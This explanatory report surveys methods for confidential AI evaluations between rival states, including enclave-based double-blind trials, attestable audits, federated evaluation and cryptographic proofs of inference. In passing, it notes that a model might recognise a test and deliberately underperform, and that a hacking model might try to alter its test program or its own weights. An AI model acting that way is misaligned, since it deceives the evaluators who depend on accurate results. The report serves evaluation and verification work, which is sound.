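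Trask and colleagues allow hidden code but limit what it can do. Even a secret program consists of simple steps that aren't secret, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers. Open-source libraries like PyTorch provide functions for these steps, and anyone can check that a given function doesn't use the network. The two sides agree on an allowlist of functions that can neither send data out of the enclave nor write it anywhere from which it would be sent. A can then hide parts of its code. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts call only functions on the list, and B receives a signed confirmation. If none of the permitted functions can send B's tasks out, no combination of them should be able to either. B can hide parts of its scoring code in the same way.

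This compromise depends on A being able to write its secret code using only functions that B can inspect. In the 2026 trial, Google couldn't do this for all of its code. The evaluator accepted the gap, but a rival government might not.

The allowlist also has to let the result out, and how much could leak that way depends on what the result contains. If B receives only a pass or fail for each of its 200 tasks, it gets at most 200 bits per run. A terabyte of weights is eight trillion bits, so even scoring code written to smuggle out the weights would need 40 billion runs. If A receives only the total score, it learns less than eight bits. But B may well want the full answers to see why the model failed, and those could carry much more.

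The allowlist also does not show that the hidden code leaves the evaluation untampered. A could weaken the model's answers using only permitted arithmetic, without sending any data out. B's tasks would stay secret, but B would receive a wrong score.

### The seven steps for A and B

Trask and colleagues combine these methods in a seven-step procedure. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, also describe a seven-step workflow between an AI owner and an evaluator. The software that coordinates it is PySyft, an open-source program from OpenMined. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that PySyft handles the submission, approval and running of each side's confidential material. For A and B, the steps would be:

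1. A gathers its weights and inference code. B gathers its 200 tasks and scoring code. They confirm that they want to go ahead.
2. One of them, say A, starts a GPU enclave in a commercial cloud and pays for it. The enclave contains the operating system, drivers and PySyft. A can turn the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. A and B each ask the enclave for a signed hash of its software and check it.
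4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions. A might supply a dummy model that accepts text and returns nonsense, so B can make sure its scoring code works without seeing the real model. They can skip this step if both use a standard interface.
5. A uploads its weights and code, and B uploads its tasks and code. Either can black out parts of the code.
6. Each side receives the other's code with the blacked-out parts hidden, along with the confirmation that those parts use only permitted functions. Each reviews the code and tells the enclave whether it approves.
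7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the evaluation and sends the result to whichever side or sides they chose when they submitted the code. They then shut the enclave down.

A's weights and B's tasks are already in the enclave at step 5, before either side has approved the other's code. Until then, both sides rely on PySyft to block any code from running.

Step 2 also assumes that a cloud company has physical possession of the computer. If the computer were in one of A's government buildings, A's engineers could open the case and do much more than turn it off.

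### Who must be trusted, and for what

Asad and colleagues write that an AMD enclave replaces trust in many parties with "concentrated trust in one", AMD. They make an exception for the host, which the design assumes may use software to spy on the virtual machine but won't physically attack the running chip. In a commercial cloud, one company usually runs the host software and holds the hardware, so customers trust it not to tamper with the hardware even though they distrust its software. Researchers have already broken some enclaves through physical access.

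Gloria Z considers the manufacturers' keys the hardest problem. Anyone who obtains a chip's key, or can certify a new one, could in principle sign a convincing report for any software without having the chip. She thinks states would probably refuse to rely only on manufacturers based in one country.

For A and B, the full list looks like this:

| Who | What A and B must trust them to do | What could happen otherwise |
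| --- | --- | --- |
| Processor manufacturer (Intel or AMD) | Build chips without backdoors, protect the signing keys, certify only genuine chips, and write secure firmware | A fake enclave passes every check, or a real one exposes its memory |
| GPU manufacturer (Nvidia) | Do the same for GPUs, and publish correct hashes and lists of revoked certificates | A compromised GPU looks healthy and exposes the weights and tasks |
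| Host | Not attack the hardware physically, and keep it running | The host extracts secrets from the machine or stops the evaluation |
| Attestation service, if they use one | Check the reports honestly | The service approves a machine that should have failed. A and B can avoid this by checking reports themselves, but in the 2026 trial Google's services both signed and verified them |
| Authors of the shared software, including the operating system, PyTorch and PySyft | Write code without backdoors or serious flaws, and enforce the approvals and the allowlist | The software leaks data even though its hash is correct. A and B can reduce this risk by reading the code |
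| Whoever builds the shared software, if the builds aren't reproducible | Build it from the published code and add nothing | The machine runs something that neither side has read |
| The other state | For A, submit the right model and run it honestly. For B, submit a fair test and score it honestly | The secrets stay safe, but the score is misleading |

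## Evaluations already run inside secure enclaves

OpenMined has taken part in two public trials that ran one organisation's tests on another's model inside an enclave. The 2024 trial was a rehearsal, and the 2026 trial used real secrets. Between the two, researchers at Cambridge built a prototype that ties an evaluation's score to the model people later use. The participants were all on good terms, so they could accept gaps that A and B might not.

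### A rehearsal with stand-ins

The 2024 trial paired Anthropic with the British government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they wanted to find out whether two organisations could agree on a computation involving both their secrets. The trial did not test how well the hardware resists attack. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential tests.

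Each organisation set up a small group of servers to run a "Datasite", OpenMined's name for a server that holds confidential files and controls what outsiders may do with them. Each Datasite held the stand-in and a mock version of it. The enclave ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud on an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU. To connect the three, the organisations had to change their firewall rules and approve the connection.

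A researcher on either side could look at the mock files, write evaluation code that worked with them, and submit it. The code came with policies on which files it would use, when it could run, and who would receive the output. Staff at both organisations read the code and signed it. The Datasites then sent the model and the five rows to the enclave over an encrypted connection, and the researcher who started the job received the results.

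Writing, reviewing and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the other 27 minutes agreeing on what to run. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues think ordinary engineering could shorten the computing time, so they see the time people spend making decisions as the real problem. Some participants found the process too technical and wanted something like the padlock icon that browsers use to mark a secure connection.

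A half-hour approval call would be remarkably fast between rivals. The people on this call wanted the trial to work, had nothing to lose from a leak, and were approving a simple run of a small model. B's engineers would search A's code for hidden leaks, and a padlock would reassure them only if they trusted whoever had programmed it. The team had planned to measure how long each organisation took to collect its internal approvals, but it published only the length of the call. The internal approval times would have been more useful to A and B, since their officials would have to agree before any engineer could join a call.

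The reviewers could also see the model's full architecture, the arrangement of layers that the weights fill in. This did no harm because GPT-2's architecture is public, but a laboratory with an unreleased model would usually want to keep its architecture secret. The evaluation code could import any outside software package, so the main defence against leaks was the reviewers' reading of the code. The allowlist in the 2026 procedure partly addresses both problems.

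OpenMined later acknowledged that the rehearsal had provided useful feedback but had not achieved the main goal of having two organisations protect assets they actually needed to keep secret.

### Tying a score to the model people use

Even if the enclave works perfectly and B gets its score, A could still release a different model the next day. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a way for later users to check that they are talking to the model an auditor tested.

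Their protocol has three stages. Each uses a newly started enclave, which the participants check by remote attestation before they send it anything.

1. **Preparation.** The owner uploads the full model. The enclave compresses it by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantization, and publishes a signed statement containing the hashes of both versions. Anyone can then confirm that the small model came from the large one. An owner whose model already fits in the enclave can skip this stage.
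2. **Audit.** The owner uploads the model, and the auditor uploads its dataset and scoring code. The enclave runs them in a sandbox, a closed-off area where malicious code from either side can't interfere with the program that does the measuring. It releases a single overall score, along with a signed statement that links the score to the hashes of the model, the dataset and the code. Both go into a public log.
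3. **Use.** A third enclave serves the model to the public. It fetches the earlier statements from the log and includes them in its own attestation report. When the owner loads a model, the enclave computes its hash and shuts down if it doesn't match. A user checks the report and sends an encrypted prompt. The answer comes back with a signed statement that ties together the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

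If a model with a good score gives a dangerous answer, the user can take that last statement to a regulator as evidence. B could use the same method by sending A's public service a harmless question and confirming that the reply came from the file B had tested with its 200 tasks.

That would partly meet the fourth condition, that the model tested is the one that matters. But A would have to agree to serve its model from enclaves, and it could still keep a stronger one elsewhere. The published pseudocode also seems to contain an error. The enclave signs only the hashes of the model and the audit, although the text says the signature also covers the score. In a working version, the signature would have to cover the score, or someone could publish a false score alongside a genuine signature.

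Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model with eight billion weights, inside Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These enclaves can't use a GPU, so the model ran on CPUs, compressed to four bits per weight. The researchers used 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many subjects. XSum asks for short summaries of documents, which a program compares with reference summaries. ToxicChat contains messages from users, some of them attempts to trick the model into misbehaving. They then repeated the tests without an enclave, on CPUs and on a GPU.

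| | Enclave | Same number of cores, no enclave | Same hourly price, no enclave | GPU, no enclave, uncompressed model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries (XSum) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies (ToxicChat) | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

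Schnabl and colleagues report that their enclave costs 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as a GPU. But by their prices, the enclave's $5.80 is about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The figure of 21.7 fits a comparison between the GPU and an ordinary processor without an enclave. Either way, most of the extra cost comes from not using a GPU. The researchers expect that a version on GPUs with enclave support could reduce the overhead to about five times.

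If A's model wrote 1,000 tokens for each of B's 200 tasks, the run would cost less than $12 at these prices, which would hardly matter to a government. But it would take about 30 hours, compared with 17 minutes on the GPU, and these figures are for a model far smaller than any that would worry B. Hacking agents would take even longer, since they may work through many steps on each task.

The enclave itself doesn't seem to have changed the model's answers. MMLU accuracy varied by four points across the three processor set-ups, which is within the range of chance for 500 questions and a model whose output is partly random. The GPU version did better mainly because its weights weren't compressed and it could process more text at once.

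For B, the compression is a serious weakness. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that an owner could have the small model audited, deploy the large one, and use the signed statement to argue that the audit is a good approximation for the deployed model. In their tests, the compressed model scored more than seven points lower on MMLU, while its rate of toxic replies hardly changed. Compression could also weaken a dangerous skill, and B would then underestimate A's large model. The signature shows where the small model came from, but B would need separate evidence that it was as capable as the large one.

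Amazon both designs Nitro and runs the computers, so its customers can't rely on a separate chip maker to guard against a dishonest host. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several companies' enclaves and letting each party decide later which result to believe. This could give A and B more confidence in the score, because each might trust a different manufacturer. But the weights and the tests would then sit in all of those machines, and a flaw in any of them would expose both.

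### The first run with real secrets

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced that two outside evaluators had separately tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its closed models, with prompts that Google couldn't see. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

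MLCommons had restricted access to its prompts before the trial. According to Trask and colleagues, the suppliers wrote them under strict secrecy agreements, and MLCommons didn't share them widely even with the working groups that had defined the hazards. AVERI used prompts from a reserve set that no model had processed. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

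The partners followed the seven-step procedure on a single H100 GPU in Google's cloud, with Intel TDX protecting the rest of the machine. Google streamed the weights into the enclave. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's answers, which its own staff judged. OpenMined reports that Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers, and that neither evaluator saw the weights.

AVERI therefore received full answers. This made the evaluation easier because people could judge the answers, and nobody had to write a scoring program that both sides would accept. Google gave up little by sharing the answers, because anyone can already pay to send Flash-Lite prompts and read the replies. A's model, however, is unreleased, so A might insist that B receive only a score.

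The tests also differed from B's. AILuminate measures how a model responds to hazardous requests, so a model that refuses them does well. B wants to test the model with its safeguards off. An enclave could in principle run either test, but B's would require A to supply a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and that version would do more harm if it leaked.

The technical report and the announcements by Google and OpenMined do not give any safety scores, the number of prompts or the length of the run. The technical report puts the computing overhead at less than 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia blog post, not from the trial.

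Withholding the scores leaves outsiders with little to judge by, but it isn't a flaw in the method, since two governments might well keep their scores secret too. A simple check would have been to send a set of public prompts to both the model in the enclave and the ordinary Gemini service, and publish how closely the answers agreed. The technical report mentions no such comparison.

### Google's many roles

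Trask and colleagues are open about three gaps in the trial, and all three left the evaluators relying on Google.

The allowlist needs open-source functions, but Google runs Gemini partly with proprietary ones, and the team found that replacing them would take too much engineering for this project. AVERI therefore couldn't read some of the code that handled the prompts in readable form, and the allowlist couldn't cover it. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement. Google's model server used a type of connection that works only between programs on the same machine, which makes a leak less likely but doesn't rule out that the unread code could have sent the prompts out another way.

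The operating system was hard to verify because each build takes Google's private signing keys as an input, so someone who compiles the published source without those keys can't produce an identical file. Google also publishes the hashes that users should expect, and outsiders have validated the build process, but an evaluator can confirm only that the machine runs the system Google released.

The remaining gap was in the attestation. Google's services both signed and verified the report on the enclave's software, so an evaluator had to rely on Google to confirm what was running on Google's own machine.

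Google also owned both the model and the cloud. An enclave's protection is most convincing when the host is a third party with no interest in the test, but here the evaluators were hiding their prompts from the company that had physical control of the computer. There is no sign that Google tried to see the prompts, though the evaluators still had to trust it at several points where the method is meant to make trust unnecessary.

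For AVERI and Singapore, that was probably reasonable. They were working with a company that wanted the trial to succeed and would have badly damaged its reputation by cheating a national institute. MLCommons can also commission new prompts if the old ones leak. B's position would be much worse if A owned the model, ran the computer, built its operating system and vouched for the result. The 2024 rehearsal was more neutral, since neither Anthropic nor the British institute owned the cloud, but nothing in it needed protection.

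The trial was also a much harder test of whether an enclave could keep the evaluators' prompts secret than of whether it could protect the model's weights. The prompts were sent to a machine that Google, the model's owner, controlled, while the weights stayed in Google's own cloud and no evaluator came near the hardware. The trial therefore offers little evidence about whether an enclave could protect A's weights on a computer in B, or in a third country where B's agents might reach it.

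Some of these gaps look fixable. The partners could use an operating system that anyone can rebuild, and each evaluator could check the chips' signatures itself. Trask and colleagues plan to return to these weaknesses and to the proprietary code. Separating the model's owner from the host depends mainly on whether Google would send its weights to a computer that somebody else runs, rather than on engineering.

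They also speculate that enclaves could help with tests of models that are good at hacking. They suggest that if such a model tried to change its test program or its own weights, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. This would be valuable to B, but it doesn't follow from how the hashes work. The enclave hashes software as it loads, so a later change in memory might not alter the recorded hash. Detecting such a change as it happens would require some form of continuous checking, which the trial didn't test.

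### Looking inside the model

In both of OpenMined's trials, the evaluators sent prompts and studied the answers. A model that recognises a test can give deliberately poor answers, so some evaluators also want to examine what happens inside it. Tlaie and Farrell argued for these "deeper-than-black-box" evaluations in 2025. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has since designed an enclave for these evaluations.

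McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe the design. They work with Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave services and provided the platform. An evaluator could use the system in four ways:

- It could record the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model works on a prompt.
- It could alter those numbers and watch how the model's behaviour changes.
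- In a model made up of specialised parts called experts, it could see which ones handle a given prompt.
- It could calculate how sensitive the model's output is to small changes in the input.

The enclave would have to restrict and monitor outgoing data much more strictly than if it released only a simple score. The activations for one token in one layer of a large model are usually thousands of numbers, and they can reveal how the owner built the model. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that even the size of the weights file or of the code that serves the model can be highly sensitive. Deeper access would make it harder for A to hide a capability from B, but easier for B to learn how A's model works.

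Each of these projects also built its own protocol, so new partners with different secrets would have to start again. *Cove* (2026) provides a framework of reusable building blocks, in which one attested computation can feed into the next. It shows how to express several kinds of audit with these blocks, including "bilateral capability verification", which seems closest to what A and B need. The released code works on Intel TDX, but the end-to-end demonstration covers only a confidential benchmark.

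In March 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed a research agreement with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) lists national security among the reasons why models, data or tests may have to stay secret. The two organisations plan to use PySyft, and the results should feed into voluntary standards. The announcement does not name a model to test or a foreign partner. Its examples of what to measure are effects on workers and productivity, not weapons risks.

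With that agreement, the American, British and Singaporean governments have all turned to the same nonprofit's software, which could make it easier for them to run evaluations together. China would have to decide whether to trust a tool that its rival's government had helped develop, although Chinese engineers could at least read its source code.

### From one chip to many machines

The 2026 trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fairly old model. The *Gemini 2.5* report counts Flash and anything below it among the smaller models in the series, which Google trained by distillation. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* page dates a preview to June 2025, and by March 2026 Google had published test results for a newer version in *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026). The tested model was more than a year old when Google announced the trial, and it ran on one GPU, though Trask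 and colleagues call it "frontier-class".

Pour Demain has run a larger model, GLM-5.1, in an enclave with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. GLM-5.1 is a Chinese open model with about 744 billion weights. Pour Demain also attached vllm-lens, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that copies out a model's activations. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that protection made GLM-5.1 about 33% slower with the tool running and about 7% slower without it.

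The difference comes from the way a processor directs a GPU. Producing a single token takes hundreds of separate instructions. To save time, the software normally records the sequence once and replays it with a single command for each token. The tool has to copy data out between instructions, so it can't use the recording, and the processor has to send every instruction individually. In an enclave, all of that traffic passes through encryption, so the delays add up. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a redesigned tool could keep the recording for the layers the evaluator isn't examining.

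In a second set of timings, a run took 0.445 seconds with neither the inspection tool nor the enclave, 1.567 seconds with the tool alone, and 2.168 seconds with both. Inspecting the model inside the enclave therefore took nearly five times as long as running it normally, but most of the slowdown came from the tool and would have occurred on an unprotected machine too.

These results suggest that an enclave can run a very large model at a tolerable speed, although they come from a company that sells enclaves. They are weaker evidence that an enclave can keep a model secret, because GLM-5.1's weights are already public. The links between H200 GPUs are also unencrypted, as in the H100, which is from the same generation, and McCann-Sayles and Verma don't explain how the eight GPUs exchanged data.

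There are few independent measurements of how much enclaves slow down Nvidia's GPUs. Tinfoil (2026) looked for earlier studies before publishing its own tests in June 2026. For the H100's generation, it found work on single GPUs and only one paper on several at once, which relied on emulated drivers. It found no studies of the newer Blackwell generation.

The largest models run on many machines at once, which creates problems that a bigger chip wouldn't solve. A and B would have to verify every processor and GPU in the group and protect the connections between them. They would also need to agree on how to schedule the work, track its progress and split the cost. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned in 2024 that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal details of the model even if nobody could read the messages, and they called for research on the problem before anyone scaled up.

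Trask and colleagues describe the next milestone as a cluster of many machines with encrypted connections and a way to hide the model's architecture. Both double-blind trials so far have used a single GPU, and the test with eight GPUs did not use a secret model.

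## Federated evaluation and cryptographic methods

The double-blind trials put the weights and the test tasks on one machine and relied on chips to keep them apart. Federated evaluation instead keeps one of the two with its owner, and several cryptographic methods use mathematics rather than a chip to protect secrets. So far, the methods that hide both the weights and the tasks without a trusted chip have run only on models much smaller than A's is likely to be.

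### Taking the model to the data

In a federated evaluation, each site that holds test data runs the same model on its own data and sends back only the results, such as an accuracy score.

In federated training, which is better known than federated evaluation, each site trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the weight changes to a coordinator, which merges them into one improved model. In federated evaluation, the weights stay fixed and each site returns scores. This is safer for the data holders because weight changes can carry traces of the training data, while a score reveals much less about the test data.

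Medicine uses federated evaluation because hospitals can rarely share patient records, and a model that works well on one hospital's scans may do badly on another's. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) describes the design of MedPerf, a federated evaluation platform run by MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate benchmark. A benchmark's creator registers several software packages. One converts each hospital's data to a common format, others contain reference models, and another calculates the scores. After an administrator approves the benchmark, each hospital runs the packages on its own computers, so the model is often tested on patients unlike those in its training data.

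B would like this arrangement because its 200 tasks would never leave the institute. But the model would have to run there, so A would have to send B a working copy of its weights. A company selling software to hospitals may accept that risk because it can sue a customer who copies the model, but A has no such remedy against a rival state.

Federated evaluation suits open models much better than closed ones. An American and a Chinese institute could each run secret tests on the same open model at home and then exchange scores. Neither would see the other's tests, but each would have to trust the other's score.

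MedPerf's developers have turned to enclaves to protect the model as well as the data. Trask and colleagues mention that in 2026 the platform evaluated encrypted medical imaging models inside Google's Confidential Space, the same cloud service that hosted the double-blind trial. *TRUCE* (2024) had already proposed a similar arrangement for private tests of language models. Because the enclave is in Google's cloud, the hospital data presumably has to go there too. This protects the model but gives up the main advantage of federated evaluation, which is that the data stays at the hospital.

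### Reporting scores from home

Two states can also evaluate their models without moving them. They agree on a test, each runs it on its own models, and they exchange the scores, so nothing secret crosses the border.

But A can train its model on the questions beforehand, and B has no evidence that A ran the test at all. If A reports that its model solved 12 of 200 tasks, it may have tested a weaker model, made little effort to draw out the model's abilities, or invented the number.

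*MedBench v4* (2025), a Chinese benchmark for medical AI, partly remedies this by letting a developer download a randomly chosen set of questions, run its model privately and upload the answers. The benchmark's server keeps the correct answers and scores the uploaded ones. If B used this method, A could not inflate or deflate the score by changing the marking, and B's answer key would stay secret. But A would see all 200 tasks, and it could still upload answers from another model or from a person.

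### Asking questions about the training data

Outsiders can also learn something about a model from its training data. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open language models, tried this with OpenMined. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* explains that they wanted to find out whether a model had learned from dangerous biological material, without letting the evaluator read the data.

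EleutherAI kept the dataset on its own server. The evaluator used mock data to write a search program and submitted it for approval, the same procedure as in OpenMined's 2024 rehearsal.

The dataset had more than 200,000 documents, mostly ordinary web pages. The British AI Safety Institute had added private documents about three fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous pathogens: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, influenza, and the respiratory virus RSV. The program ranked documents by how often they used each search term, giving more weight to terms that were rare in other documents.

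The search worked fairly well for "subtilis". It found 79% of the relevant documents, and 79% of what it returned was relevant. For "RSV" it found 60% of the relevant documents, but only 11% of what it returned was relevant. For "influenza" it found 57% of the relevant documents, and 21% of what it returned was relevant. In all, the search flagged about 60 documents. EleutherAI inspected the results and released only a summary to the evaluator.

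The partners could calculate these percentages because they knew which documents were relevant. B would not know which of A's documents were relevant, so if a search found nothing, B could not tell whether the dataset was clean or the search had missed something. The partners advised evaluators to test their methods thoroughly beforehand.

This method would also protect A much better than it would protect B. A would read B's search terms, which could show which pathogens worry B's experts. A could also remove anything embarrassing from the dataset before running the program on it. EleutherAI and OpenMined left for future work the problem of proving that the program ran on the promised data.

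OpenMined had used much the same method in 2023 to let researchers study the French video site Dailymotion. According to Beers and Toner, the researchers found that the site's algorithm did not disproportionately promote suggestive videos. In OpenMined's deployments up to early 2025, the owner could refuse any question. Beers and Toner suggest that a law could force companies to answer important ones, but B's parliament can't pass a law that binds a laboratory in A.

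### Splitting each secret in two

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result together while each keeps its input secret. It can do this by splitting every secret number into random-looking pieces.

Suppose one of A's weights is 3, and both sides count only from 0 to 9, starting again at 0 after 9. A picks a random number, say 8, keeps it, and sends B the number 5. The two numbers add up to 13, which wraps around to 3. B cannot learn anything about the weight from the 5 alone, because A could have picked any number to keep. B splits the numbers that represent its tasks in the same way.

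To add two secret numbers, each side adds the pieces it holds. To multiply them, the two sides must exchange messages, and a large model performs billions of multiplications for every token it produces. At the end, the two sides combine only the pieces of the result.

A never sees the tasks, B never sees the weights, and neither side has to trust a chip or a host. Basic versions assume that both sides follow the instructions, so B could receive a wrong score if A cheated during the calculation. Stronger versions can catch this cheating but require more computation, and they can't stop A from entering a weaker model's weights at the start.

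*Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing* (2021) used a two-party version to test a company's private model on several hospitals' private scans, a problem MedPerf later addressed with an enclave. Language models are much harder to test this way because of their size. *FESC* (2026), a paper on private processing of long texts, cites a system called PUMA that can run LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion weights, in five minutes.

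A model runs through its weights again for each new token. If each token took five minutes and each answer were 1,000 tokens long, B's 200 tasks would take almost two years, compared with about 17 hours if five minutes were enough for a whole answer. A's model would probably be many times larger than LLaMA-7B, and every message between the two sides would have to cross a border.

### Computing on encrypted tasks

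Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. In a toy version, B wants to multiply its secret number, 5, by A's secret weight, 3. B first multiplies the 5 by a private key, 7, and sends A the result, 35. A multiplies that by 3 and returns 105. B divides by 7 and gets 15, without A ever seeing the 5. This cipher is easy to break, and B can work out A's weight from the answer, but the real method follows the same pattern with far stronger mathematics.

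This would be attractive to A and B. A's weights would stay on A's computers. B would send its tasks to A encrypted, A would return encrypted answers, and only B would hold the key. B could learn about the weights only from the answers, as any user of a closed model can.

The method does not show that A used the right model or did the calculation correctly. A could run a weak model on the encrypted tasks, and B would decrypt poor answers without knowing why they were poor.

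In recent papers, the largest model that researchers have run under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) is Llama-3-8B, which has eight billion weights. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs it on a 128-token input using one Nvidia H100. That input is about a hundred words, and a realistic hacking task could easily be longer. *Cachemir* (2026) focuses on generating text and uses the same model and two smaller ones.

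Encrypted numbers take up much more space than unencrypted ones. *Cachemir*'s settings pack 32,768 numbers into one encrypted block, which can reach about 29 megabytes. The same numbers would normally fit in 64 kilobytes at two bytes each. The data therefore grows by a factor of up to about 440, and every operation has to process all of it. *TurboFHE* (2026) spreads the work over several GPUs, but a model with hundreds of billions of weights would still be a far larger workload.

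The calculations are also approximate. *Cachemir* found that Llama-3-8B was the most sensitive of its three models to the resulting errors. If A's model failed one of B's encrypted tasks, B would have to consider whether the model would have succeeded without encryption.

Neither of these methods proves by itself that A was honest, but hiding the prompts may make checking easier. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that a system which already hides the prompts can also verify the model's work with little extra overhead. This is plausible because a host that can't read the prompts can't tell a planted check from a real task. Adding verification doesn't reduce the overhead of the private computation itself.

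### Proving which model answered

A cryptographic proof of inference (running a model to get an answer) directly addresses whether the state running the model is honest. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider can commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

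For A and B, a proof would work roughly like this:

1. A publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them.
2. A runs the model on a prompt and records the intermediate numbers.
3. A encodes the record so that any mistake spreads widely through it. It then opens a few places that it could not have predicted, and these form the proof.
4. B checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer. It doesn't need the weights.

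If the proof is also *zero-knowledge*, B learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. Many people call all such proofs zero-knowledge, but some of the systems below don't have this property.

Zero-knowledge proofs for large models have progressed quickly. In February 2026, Pal and colleagues still described them as infeasible. In November, Anthropic released FlashProve, which works on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with about 400 billion weights. Only about 16 billion of those weights are active for any one token, which makes the task easier than it would be if all of them were active.

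Two other systems appeared the same month. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves complete answers from models of around 32 billion weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) checks a random sample of the calculation without changing the provider's ordinary software. zkLLM, from 2024, is a useful baseline. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM's speed, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported FlashProve's overhead.

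| System | Largest model shown | What one proof covers | Time or slowdown | Does it hide the weights from B? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | One run of the model | 388 seconds for Llama-2-7B | Yes |
| Sable | About 32 billion | Every token of the answer | 41–50 times | No |
| FlashProve | About 400 billion | One token by default | 70–95 times | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion, with partial tests up to 30 billion | A random sample of the calculation | 450 seconds for one proof at 0.6 billion | Yes |

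Sable's figures give an idea of what B's evaluation might cost. Solberg reports that a proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU and costs 6.4 cents. If each of B's tasks and its answer fitted into 4,096 tokens:

- Time: 200 × 92.5 seconds = 18,500 seconds, or a little over five hours. Computing the same tokens without proofs would take about six to eight minutes.
- Cost: 200 × $0.064 = $12.80.
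- Checking: 200 × 19 seconds, or just over an hour on one processor core.

A government could easily afford this, even for a model many times larger. Testing hacking agents this way would take more computation, since they read and write far more text, but it is still feasible. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proved a complete run of a coding assistant in under 100 seconds.

A would not want to use Sable itself, because its proofs reveal some information about the model. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights completely. At 200 proofs per evaluation, B would have that many after about 95 evaluations, and partial leaks would concern A well before then. FlashProve avoids this problem, but its default proof confirms only one token. It can check a whole reply, but only to a looser standard.

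The proof systems also change the model slightly. They work with whole numbers, while language models normally use decimal arithmetic that can give slightly different results on different machines. Sable and FlashProve therefore prove the behaviour of a whole-number copy. Sable's copy of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original only 86.3% of the time. Scores on ordinary tests change much less, and Sable's copies of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals in general knowledge and school mathematics. B would still want evidence that the copy had kept the dangerous skills B was testing for.

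Song avoids the copy by checking the original calculation, with a margin for rounding. FlashProve-Next saves time by checking only random parts of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also uses sampling, and its developers ran it once on a model with 70 billion weights.

Sampling is a good defence against a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, because the substitution affects most of the calculation. It is weaker against sandbagging. With FlashProve-Next's default settings, a provider could replace almost half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song also says that the system doesn't guard against a provider that does the full calculation and then makes small changes to the output. A might need to change only one line of a working cyberattack to make it fail. Stricter settings would catch smaller changes but take longer.

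### Why the prover sees the prompts

A zero-knowledge proof protects A's weights from B, but it does not protect B's tasks from A. Whoever computes the proof has to run the model on the prompt and record the computation, which requires both the weights and the prompt in readable form. Song describes the provider as holding "all weights, keys and user data".

To compute the proofs, A would therefore have to read all 200 tasks, while B would need A's weights. A neutral third party would see both the weights and the tasks, and using an enclave would again require trusting the chip. In principle, A could process the tasks under homomorphic encryption and then prove that it had done so correctly. But it would have to prove a far larger calculation than the original, and none of the systems in the table does this.

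Cryptographic proofs would be more useful when states A and B have agreed on a test and each runs it at home. A already knows the questions, so it doesn't matter that A can read them while proving its score, and B would no longer have to take that score on trust. But A could still have trained its model on the questions beforehand.

B could reduce that risk by revealing its tasks only after A had committed to a model. A could not then retrain that model without breaking the commitment, and B could keep the answer key and do the scoring itself. B would get one result it could believe, but A would have read the 200 tasks, so B could not safely reuse them on A's next model.

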